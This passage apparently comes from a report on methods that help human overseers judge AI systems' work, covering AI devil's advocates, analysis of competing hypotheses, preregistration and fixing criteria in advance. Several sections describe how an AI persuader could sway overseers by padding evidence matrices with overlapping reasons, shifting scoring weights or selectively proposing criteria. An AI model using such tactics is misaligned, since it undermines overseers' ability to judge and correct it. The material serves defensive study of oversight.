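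Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Most participants in the AI conditions received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all received a summary too, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate messages contributed.

Another problem is that the study counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously for anyone, so the system could have raised the score merely by helping people agree. It is a little odd that a package that included a devil's advocate produced more agreement, and the summaries may be the reason.

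The task also suited the role because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The groups therefore began with real disagreement, as the mixed groups in Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment did. Córdova and colleagues suggest a harder test in which everyone starts out favouring the same wrong candidate, which is the situation where people usually recommend a devil's advocate.

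Earlier results were less favourable. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) compared no facilitation, a single message asking people to share information, a human facilitator and GPT-4o across 281 groups doing a hidden profile task. GPT-4o got people to share more, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. The newer system used a stronger model and could interrupt early agreement, and either could explain the difference in results.

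Two other studies looked at groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The AI had a subtle effect on decisions, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the mental effort.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, an AI system posted its own counterarguments, usually as questions, every eight turns. This made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors couldn't tell which messages came from a person. In this condition,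 juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

Hiding the junior's objection behind the AI also makes it weaker evidence, because the seniors don't learn that a colleague has real doubts. They see what looks like one more objection from a system that always objects. The study measured how participants felt and how much they took part, so it doesn't show whether either system led to better decisions.

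An AI critic as persuasive as the systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could also talk a panel out of a correct conclusion. If the critic and the system under review are copies of the same model, they may miss the same flaws.

### Critics of AI companies' risk reports

AI companies now publish reports in which they argue that their models pose an acceptable risk. A devil's advocate is well suited to testing these reports, because the company writes the argument and gains if readers accept it. An early example is Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, in which the company concluded that there was a very low risk of its models taking harmful actions on their own. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

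A reviewer says whether the argument holds up, and may agree with it, while a devil's advocate has to build the best case that the model is dangerous. Internal critics of either kind work for the company whose conclusion they are examining. The Promoter of the Faith also worked for the Church, but a candidate's supporters couldn't proceed without answering him. An equivalent rule would prevent a company from releasing a model until it had published the critic's objections and its own replies.

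Readers would also need to know how good the critic is. A company could measure this by planting errors in draft reports, such as a misreported test result or an omitted failure, and counting how many the critic finds. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, readers have far more reason to trust a report that passes review by a critic who found 18 of 20 than by one who found four.

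## Analysis of competing hypotheses

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts begin with several possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, whereas a devil's advocate attacks the conclusion a group already favours. Richards Heuer developed the method for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. According to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, he spent 24 years as an operations officer before taking up analytic methods in 1975. He describes the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book that collects and updates articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

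### The eight steps

Suppose an audit of programs written by an AI coding tool found serious flaws last month and none this month, and a panel of overseers wants to know why.

1. List the hypotheses. People with different backgrounds suggest as many explanations as they can before anyone judges them. This panel settles on three: the tool has improved, the audit missed the flaws, or the tool had easier tasks this month.
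2. List the evidence for and against each one. This includes the panel's own assumptions, and anything that should have happened under a hypothesis but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking whether that item fits or contradicts each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that fits all of them to a separate list.
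5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by how little contradicts them. Supporting evidence counts for far less.
6. Test how sensitive the ranking is to the few items that decide it. Ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including those that lost.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

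| Evidence | Tool improved | Audit missed flaws | Easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit found no serious flaws | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The developer says the tool has improved | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The tasks were as hard as last month's | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| A second team found serious flaws in the same programs | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts |
| Contradictions | 1 | 0 | 2 |

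The panel drops the first two rows at step 4 because the developer would probably claim an improvement in any case, so the claim doesn't help the panel choose. The ranking then depends heavily on the second team's findings. If those turn out to be false alarms, nothing contradicts either of the first two hypotheses and they tie. The panel should therefore check the second team's work first.

### The errors it was meant to prevent

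Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have enough. He called this satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. This can lead them to the wrong answer because much of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fits other explanations. For example, a doctor can learn from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is.

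The method also targets confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief or to give such evidence extra weight. The matrix serves as a memory aid, since few people can keep track of how dozens of items bear on five hypotheses. For an overseer, the main benefit is some protection against a persuader who presents only the evidence for one side. Ten true claims are less convincing once the overseer can see in the matrix that nine of them fit the rival explanation equally well.

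Another error is to dismiss an explanation because nobody has found evidence for it. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if that were true. He was writing after the tests, when it was easy to see which hypothesis had been missing.

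### How counting contradictions can mislead

The ranking rule in step 5 doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis was at the start. Suppose 90% of a tool's programs are safe and 10% have a serious flaw. A reviewer finds two warning signs in a program, each twice as common in flawed programs as in safe ones. The reviewer enters both in the matrix as contradicting "safe", and nothing contradicts "flawed", so the rule ranks "flawed" first.

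Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a different answer. The odds that the program is safe start at 9 to 1. The first sign halves them to 9 to 2, and the second halves them again to 9 to 4, so the program is still safe with probability 9/13, or about 69%. If further signs are independent, it takes four in total to make a flaw the more likely explanation.

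| Warning signs | Odds of safe to flawed | Probability of safe | First on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | Tie |
| 1 | 9 to 2 | 82% | Flawed |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | Flawed |
| 3 | 9 to 8 | 53% | Flawed |
| 4 | 9 to 16 | 36% | Flawed |

A careful reviewer might still reject the program after two signs, because a 31% risk of a serious flaw is high. But that decision would rest on how bad a mistake would be, and the reviewer would still need the 31% estimate to make it.

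Heuer describes the count as a rough ranking, tells analysts "You, not the matrix, must make the decision", and suggests that they could replace the marks with probabilities. Later versions made the scoring more mechanical. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes software that takes up to four points from a hypothesis for each item that contradicts it, depending on how reliable and relevant the item is. Supporting evidence scores zero, however strong it is. A hypothesis with four strong items in its favour and one strong item against it can therefore rank below one with almost no support and one mild item against it.

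Reviewers who agree about the evidence can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose five items mildly contradict explanation A, and three items contradict explanation B a little more strongly. One reviewer saves the score of −2 for overwhelming contradictions and gives every item −1, so A gets −5, B gets −3, and B ranks first. Another uses −2 more freely and gives it to all three items against B, so B gets −6, A still gets −5, and A ranks first.

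### Experiments on bias and accuracy

After the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. A 2009 government manual called ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Very few experiments had tested it by then.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on the 1989 gun-turret explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation read 60 items of evidence in four batches. After each batch, they divided 100 points among three possible causes: a crew member had rammed the powder in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or someone had planted a device. Half of them learned ACH from a tutorial and filled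 in a matrix as they read. The others just read the evidence and rated it at the end. The same team published the work in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, while the full set contained the least evidence against friction. At the end, both groups still gave ramming the highest average, with 36 points among ACH users and 43 among the others, compared with 32 and 29 for friction. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

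People in both groups gave evidence more weight when it supported a cause they already believed in. They seldom mistook contradicting evidence for support, but they played down its strength. The correlation between belief in a cause and later ratings of evidence for it was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which again is not a clear difference. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, so the method may reduce this bias in beginners. It did not reduce it in experienced analysts, whose correlations were 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without. These subgroups had only five or seven people each, too few for firm conclusions.

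The most direct test of accuracy came in 2018, when Karvetski, Mandel and Dhami randomly assigned half of a group of fifty UK intelligence analysts to receive ACH training and use the method. The other half got blank paper and instructions to consider all the hypotheses, name the most informative evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The analysts had to say which of four fictitious tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe, and which of them the person had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

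| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between the analysts' ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful they thought each characteristic was and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Karvetski and Mandel later summarised this experiment as showing that ACH users were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Coherent probabilities obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%. The summary slightly overstates the results, because the differences in the totals and in the errors could each have been due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that ACH improves accuracy, and weaker reason to think that it does harm.

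The last row of the table shows the one clear success for ACH. Its users were far better at recognising which characteristics were informative, as Heuer had hoped, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In the other group, analysts who recognised the informative characteristics did give more accurate probabilities. Perhaps working along the rows of the ACH matrix teaches people to judge evidence well, but the scoring rule then prevents them from using what they have learned.

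Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same fifty analysts. Most of the ACH users ignored the instruction to count only contradictions. The ACH users were also less likely than the other analysts to use the information about the tribes' sizes, which the method doesn't require. In the group without ACH, 80% drew a similar matrix without being told to. The experiment compared ACH training with what reasonably careful analysts do anyway, so it can't show how useful the matrix itself is.

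Other experiments have been no more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and the two groups gave similar ratings of the likelihood of guilt. But only around a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, so the study was a weak test of it.

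In a 2020 experiment, Karvetski and Mandel replaced exact figures with the vaguer evidence that investigators usually get. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, based on a background check and two informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure only how consistent people were. Participants who used ACH were no more consistent than those who didn't. Both groups tended to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and to give different answers to cases that were mirror images of each other.

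Two experiments from 2024 looked at parts of the method. In one, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses as columns, chose the answer that follows from counting only the supporting evidence, as did most of those who read the same information as text. Most of those who saw the hypotheses as rows chose the answer that takes contradictions into account. Swapping rows and columns takes no extra work, but one experiment with two hypotheses is weak evidence for doing it.

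The other experiment, with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, cast doubt on whether analysts have the bias that Heuer wanted to cure. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH requires. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence. That last group had just nine people, who may have differed from the others in more than their strategy.

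A later review found seven articles on six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may make it worse, although parts of the method might help. Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the studies behind it, so these publications are not fully independent evidence against ACH.

### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

In the 2018 experiment, the researchers also tried to improve the analysts' answers after the analysts had submitted them. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so they would subtract 5 points from each. Across all fifty analysts, this reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13. Averaging the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts reduced it to 9, and groups as small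 as three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

Adjusting the totals only made the typical analyst about as accurate as someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25%. That even split would have been off by 17, 10, 21 and 6 points, or 13.5 on average. The researchers found much the same when they put random numbers through both procedures, because averaging random answers also brings them close to 25% each.

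The more analysts' judgments the researchers averaged, the more accurately the result ranked the four tribes. Averaging random numbers would not have done this, so individual analysts evidently had some knowledge that their separate errors had hidden. In a classified prediction market in the US intelligence community, analysts' combined forecasts were also substantially more accurate than forecasts made on the same questions in the usual way (Stastny and Lehner, 2018).

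ACH may make averaging people's judgments less effective. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people judged the same hypotheses before and after using the method. Their averaged judgments were more accurate before they used it, and the difference grew with group size. This would happen if the method led many people to make the same mistake, since averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person.

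### The case for the method

Defenders of ACH can point out that the experiments left out much of what Heuer recommended. He wanted people with different backgrounds to suggest hypotheses together, and thought a matrix would show colleagues exactly where they disagreed. The participants worked alone and were given the hypotheses and evidence, so nobody could benefit from thinking of an explanation that others had missed. Heuer considered generating hypotheses essential, because analysts can't choose the right answer if it isn't on their list.

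The tasks were also short. The Iowa exercise took up to two hours, while an intelligence question can occupy a team for months and involve hundreds of documents. A matrix should be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember. The researchers who ran the 2018 experiment reply that they see no reason to expect ACH to help with messy problems if it doesn't help with a tidy one. That is a fair objection to the scoring rule, which has the same faults however long the task is, but it is less convincing against listing hypotheses, since the tidy problem came with a complete list.

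The best argument for the matrix is that it leaves a record. If an overseer's approval of an AI system's work turns out to be a mistake, a colleague can see which explanations the overseer considered and which item of evidence decided the matter. This would be much harder to work out from a two-page essay in favour of approval. The advantage is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments described here measured whether a second person finds mistakes more easily with a matrix. A panel could keep this advantage without counting marks, by filling the matrix with estimates of how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

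### Planted evidence

Heuer advised analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they saw no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. He also suggested noting how easily someone could have faked each item of evidence, and who had a reason to.

Counting contradictions works against this advice because it gives an advantage to whoever supplies the most items. Suppose an AI persuader argues that a program is safe, and a reviewer ranks the hypotheses "safe" and "flawed" by how many items contradict each. Praise for the program doesn't help the persuader, but every reason to doubt that there is a flaw counts against "flawed", so the persuader has an incentive to produce as many such reasons as possible. AI systems as prolific as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could easily fill a matrix.

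Many of those reasons could come from the same source. A persuader might mention that the program passed its tests, that no test raised an alarm, and that the test report recommends release. These fill three rows in the matrix but are only one piece of evidence. Heuer's method has no rule for handling this overlap. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

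Bayes' rule gives no protection either if the reviewer doesn't know which items overlap. In the earlier example, four independent warning signs reduced the probability that the program was safe from 90% to 36%. If all four came from one scan, they would count as only one sign, and the correct probability would be 82%.

ACH users can also give weak evidence too much weight. In the graffiti experiment, nobody could judge how reliable some informants were, so their claims were little better than a coin toss. Karvetski and Mandel expected ACH users to count such claims in favour of whichever explanation the informant named, and they found that users did give weight to evidence that should have favoured neither side. A planted rumour could therefore influence the ranking even if everyone knew its source was doubtful.

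Stech and Elsässer (2004) feared in *Midway Revisited* that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. They worried mainly that analysts ask how well evidence fits a hypothesis but forget to ask how often it would appear if the hypothesis were false. In their hypothetical example, analysts detect krypton gas in a country and conclude that the country is enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government could release some to make its neighbours believe it had a weapons programme.

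Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of such countries are enriching uranium, and that analysts would detect krypton in 90% of those. If they would also detect it in 1% of the other countries, a detection makes enrichment 91% likely. If pipeline tests raise that 1% to 30%, the same detection makes enrichment only 25% likely. A deceiver gains most by faking evidence that analysts strongly associate with one explanation, when the analysts haven't considered what else could produce it.

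Stech and Elsässer proposed ACH-CD, a variant of ACH for counter-deception. Analysts add deception to the list of hypotheses. For every item of evidence, they estimate how likely it would be if a given hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. Software uses the ratio of the two to list which facts a deceiver would have to hide, which ones a deceiver might fake, and which make no difference. The analysts can then concentrate on what the deceiver most needs to hide. Heuer had already suggested entering such probabilities as an option, and ACH-CD makes them compulsory. Estimating them takes longer than any other step.

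The variant also distinguishes a single bad source from a coordinated deception, which should leave a consistent pattern across many sources. A broken sensor or an informant who lies for money produces isolated anomalies.

To illustrate ACH-CD, Stech and Elsässer reconstruct how the Japanese navy could have used it before the Battle of Midway in 1942, when American deception helped US aircraft carriers ambush and sink four Japanese carriers. The reconstruction shows how the procedure works, but not that it would have succeeded, because people who know how the battle ended also know which hypotheses to list and which clues deserved attention. A real test would give analysts a mix of honest and deceptive cases without telling them which were which, then compare their accuracy on each kind with and without ACH-CD.

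In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) discusses combining ACH with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. He reports better performance when the analysis includes negative evidence, meaning things analysts looked for and didn't see. That could help against a persuader who leaves out unfavourable results, provided the reviewer knows which results should exist.

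Independent sources also seem to help. One study found that people made substantial errors when they judged a single source that might be lying, but reasoned better once separate reports supported or contradicted it. An overseer who gets all the evidence from one AI system has no separate reports to compare. The overseer could at least trace each argument back to the test or document it depends on, and give each test or document one row in the matrix, no matter how many arguments the system builds on it.

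## Fixing the criteria before seeing the arguments

Before reading the case for any answer, judges must write down their criteria, the weight of each one, and the score an answer needs to pass. Unlike writing down a private answer first, this commits them to a way of deciding while leaving them free to reach any verdict.

The rule is meant to stop arguments from swaying people by shifting their criteria, the form of undue influence that deliberative polls do not prevent. Analysis of competing hypotheses prevents it only partly, because its users can decide quite late which evidence matters most.

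### How a change of weights reverses a verdict

Suppose an overseer must choose between two versions of a program and scores each from 0 to 10 on testing and clarity. She cares more about testing, so she weights it at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3.

| | Testing | Clarity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Option B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

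An AI system now argues for option B, pointing out that colleagues will have to maintain the program for years, that unclear code is hard to repair, and that tests can be added later. If these points lead the overseer to reverse her weights, option B wins by a wide margin, even though the system may have said nothing false.

A much smaller shift, moving the weight on testing from 0.7 to 0.6, would also make option B win, by 6.6 to 6.4. If *w* is the weight on testing, option A scores 4 + 4*w* and option B scores 9 − 4*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.625. An overseer who had only a rough sense that testing mattered more would probably not notice a shift that small.

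Even if the weights are fixed, the AI system can still change the result by persuading her to change a score. If it persuades her that option B deserves 6 for testing instead of 5, option B gets 6.9 overall and wins. She therefore also needs to write down what the scores mean, for example that a 5 requires tests for half of the program's functions. It also helps to set a separate minimum. If she rules out anything below 6 on testing, option B's score of 5 eliminates it, however clear it is.

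Fixing the criteria in advance does not make them good. If clarity does matter more for this program, the AI system is right and the rule keeps the overseer from switching to the better option.

### Experiments on committing to criteria

The best-known evidence that people shift their criteria comes from hiring. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which participants assessed men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever qualifications the applicant of the favoured sex happened to have, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

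The original effect has not held up well. Tierney and colleagues (2020), a team that included Uhlmann, ran a new study that combined material from the 2005 paper and a 2007 follow-up, because the earlier samples were small. Male participants slightly favoured women for police chief, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants had almost no preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. Of 194 scientists who predicted the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

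Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or participants may have guessed what the study was about. The new study did not repeat the commitment experiment, so nobody has refuted that result. But the result is weak evidence on its own, because the later participants mostly didn't have the bias that commitment removed.

Better evidence comes from a large experiment by Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who expected to have children read about research on whether home care or day care is better for children. In one method, researchers assigned children to each kind of care at random. In the other, they matched similar children statistically. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. The rest learned the findings first and rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted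 their beliefs. Participants who had already committed to a method did not show this effect, as Ebersole had predicted in a plan filed before the experiment.

The reanalysis also included people who believed that home care was better but used day care or intended to. They presumably hoped to read that day care was just as good, yet their beliefs, not their hopes, predicted how they rated the studies. Committing to criteria early may therefore help even an overseer who has no stake in the answer, since expecting a certain answer can be enough to shift the criteria.

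It is less clear that the committed participants judged better. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it. If a program has run without trouble for ten years and then fails a new test on every input, the test is probably broken. An overseer who had promised to accept the test's result would make a mistake by keeping the promise.

### Preregistration in science

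Scientists apply the same rule when they preregister a study, filing a plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the results. The more measures a study has, the more likely it is that at least one will look favourable by chance. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. Across 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who then present that measure as the purpose of the study have done much the same as an overseer who changes her weights after seeing the scores.

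*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All the trials published from 2000 onwards were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires researchers to name their main outcome. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication.

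| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Article did not specify a main outcome | 7 | 0 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin infer that almost half of the 25 might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards. That would have brought the success rate close to its earlier level.

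The comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial had registered in advance and no earlier one had, so any other change around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found that a switch to tougher comparison treatments was unlikely to explain the drop, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

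Some of the early successes also look reliable. In three of the 17, the main outcome was death from any cause, which leaves little room for reinterpretation. Perhaps researchers tested the most effective treatments first. A low success rate isn't unusual for very large trials either. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 of them, and 33 (about 28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

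The contrast is just as large in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

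Registered reports make it hard for researchers to revise their criteria after seeing the data, but they also prevent journals from rejecting a study for having a disappointing result. The second change alone could explain the gap. If 44 out of every 100 hypotheses found support, and journals published all of those studies but only one in 30 of the other 56, about 96% of published articles would report support, even if no researcher had ever changed a criterion. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both account for part of the difference.

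Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a smaller gap in psychology when they compared preregistered publications of all kinds with the rest. The share of positive results was 64% in the preregistered publications and 79% in the others.

Filing a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered psychology studies against their plans, and only two contained no deviations. Nine of the articles disclosed none of their deviations. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but a reader who trusted the preregistration label would not have known about them. On an overseer panel, someone other than the person who scored the options should therefore compare the final scores with the original criteria.

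### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The inspector general who investigated the error found that circular reasoning had contributed to it. After seeing Mayfield's print, examiners found features in the unclear mark from Madrid that they would not otherwise have identified.

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for preventing this. The examiner records the features of the trace from the crime scene before seeing anything from the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the Mayfield error was at least part of why the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes an expanded version that covers other kinds of evidence. Experts begin with the evidence that is least likely to bias them, most objective and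 most relevant. A handwriting expert, for instance, examines the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's handwriting.

For a fingerprint, the full sequence can look like this:

1. The examiner sees only the mark from the crime scene and records its features.
2. The examiner decides whether the mark is good enough to identify a person, good enough only to rule someone out, or of no use.
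3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two. Any feature the examiner adds to the mark at this stage gets a different colour.
4. A second examiner repeats the whole process without knowing the first examiner's opinion.

The second step comes from the test procedure in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*. Like a pass mark, it is set in advance, because an examiner who has already seen a promising match may be tempted to accept a smudge they would otherwise have rejected. The colour coding and the independent second examiner come from a police workflow in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*.

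The colour coding is particularly useful because it lets examiners learn from the comparison. An examiner can easily miss a real feature until they see it in the other print. They are still allowed to record it then, but a reviewer can see from the colour how much of the match depends on features noticed late. A match with ten shared features is more convincing if the examiner recorded nine of them before the comparison than if they recorded three.

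An overseer could do something similar when reviewing a program. Before reading the AI system's explanation, she would list what the program has to do and which parts look risky. After reading it, she would use another colour to add anything she had learned. The separation would be less complete than in a fingerprint laboratory, because the AI system may have written the program as well as the explanation. Comments and variable names in the code can then influence how she interprets it before she reads the explanation.

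The case for this procedure rests largely on how errors like the Mayfield misidentification happen. A single notorious mistake shows that circular reasoning is dangerous, but not how many mistakes the procedure prevents or how many correct matches it causes examiners to miss.

### Criteria drift

People often don't know what their criteria are until they have seen some cases. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied developers setting up automatic checks on language model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading made them refine the criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers updating a marking scheme after discovering which mistakes their students commonly make. They recommend refining criteria and grading at the same time.

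A serious objection to fixing every criterion in advance is that the panel may fail to foresee one that matters. Suppose a panel decides to grade AI summaries of medical records on accuracy, length and plain language. After reading twenty summaries, one member notices that several give the correct dose of a drug but leave out that the patient is allergic to it. Nobody had thought to list dangerous omissions as a criterion. If the panel refused to add it, it could give high grades to summaries that put patients at risk.

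Drift is not always an improvement, though. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares criteria that people set before and after seeing a model's outputs. Participants, including experts who had already set criteria based on their knowledge of the field, adapted and expanded their criteria in response to the outputs. Language models that wrote criteria had a similar problem. The study raises the possibility that some of these changes were a kind of overfitting, in which the new criteria suited the outputs people had seen but would suit others less well.

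A panel could tell the difference by testing the revised criteria on new outputs whose quality is known. In the medical example, it could check whether summaries that do well under the new criteria lead doctors to make fewer mistakes. The panel has learned something if the revised criteria predict this better than the old ones did, but probably hasn't if they only raise the score of the summary that prompted the revision.

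Neither study examined drift that a persuader causes on purpose. An overseer would find this hard to detect, because whether or not anyone intended the drift, she reads something, notices a consideration she had missed and changes her criteria to include it.

### Rules for changing the criteria

A panel has at least three ways to allow for drift without giving the persuader control over it, each with a different weakness.

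| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try out the criteria on unrelated cases first | Finding oversights before anyone has argued for an answer | The real case may raise issues that the practice cases didn't |
| Log and justify every change | Making changes visible to reviewers | The justification may come from the persuader |
| Have someone who hasn't seen the argument approve changes | Preventing changes made to suit one answer | The persuader can choose which reasonable changes to suggest |

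A panel should start with practice cases, so that its criteria can change while nobody stands to gain from the change. It grades some old outputs, revises its criteria until they stop changing, and fixes them before reading the real case. But Shankar and colleagues found that criteria depend on the prompt and on the outputs a model produces for it, so a panel that practised on last year's system might have to practise again when a new one makes different mistakes. Practice is also of limited use for rare, high-stakes decisions, because there are few comparable cases to practise on.

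A log takes little effort to keep, and it is more useful if the panel scores the options under both the old and the new criteria. The change affects the choice only if the two sets of criteria produce different winners, as with the weights of 0.7 and 0.6 in the earlier example. When they do, a written justification doesn't settle whether the change is a problem, because the overseer may be repeating a reason that the AI system gave her.

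If an overseer wants to change the criteria after reading an argument, someone who hasn't read it can decide whether to approve the change. The approver sees the proposed criterion and a short reason for it, but not the options, their scores or who suggested it, and so can't favour a change because of which option it helps. The reason should be brief and neutral, since a long one would expose the approver to the same argument that persuaded the overseer.

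One-sided selection is still possible. Suppose the AI system suggests adding speed as a criterion with a weight of 0.2, with testing and clarity sharing the remaining 0.8 in the same proportion as before. Option A scores 4 on speed and option B scores 9.

| Criteria | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and clarity | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| Testing, clarity and speed | 6.24 | 6.76 |
| Testing, clarity, speed and security | 6.68 | 6.52 |

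Speed is a reasonable criterion, so the approver accepts it and option B wins. But security would have been just as reasonable. If it also has a weight of 0.2, and option A scores 9 on it and option B scores 5, option A is ahead again. The AI system never mentioned security, and an approver who only says yes or no to each suggestion has no reason to think of it. Before the approver accepts anything new, it is better to ask them what else should be on the list. They are in a good position to answer, because nobody has directed their attention to speed.

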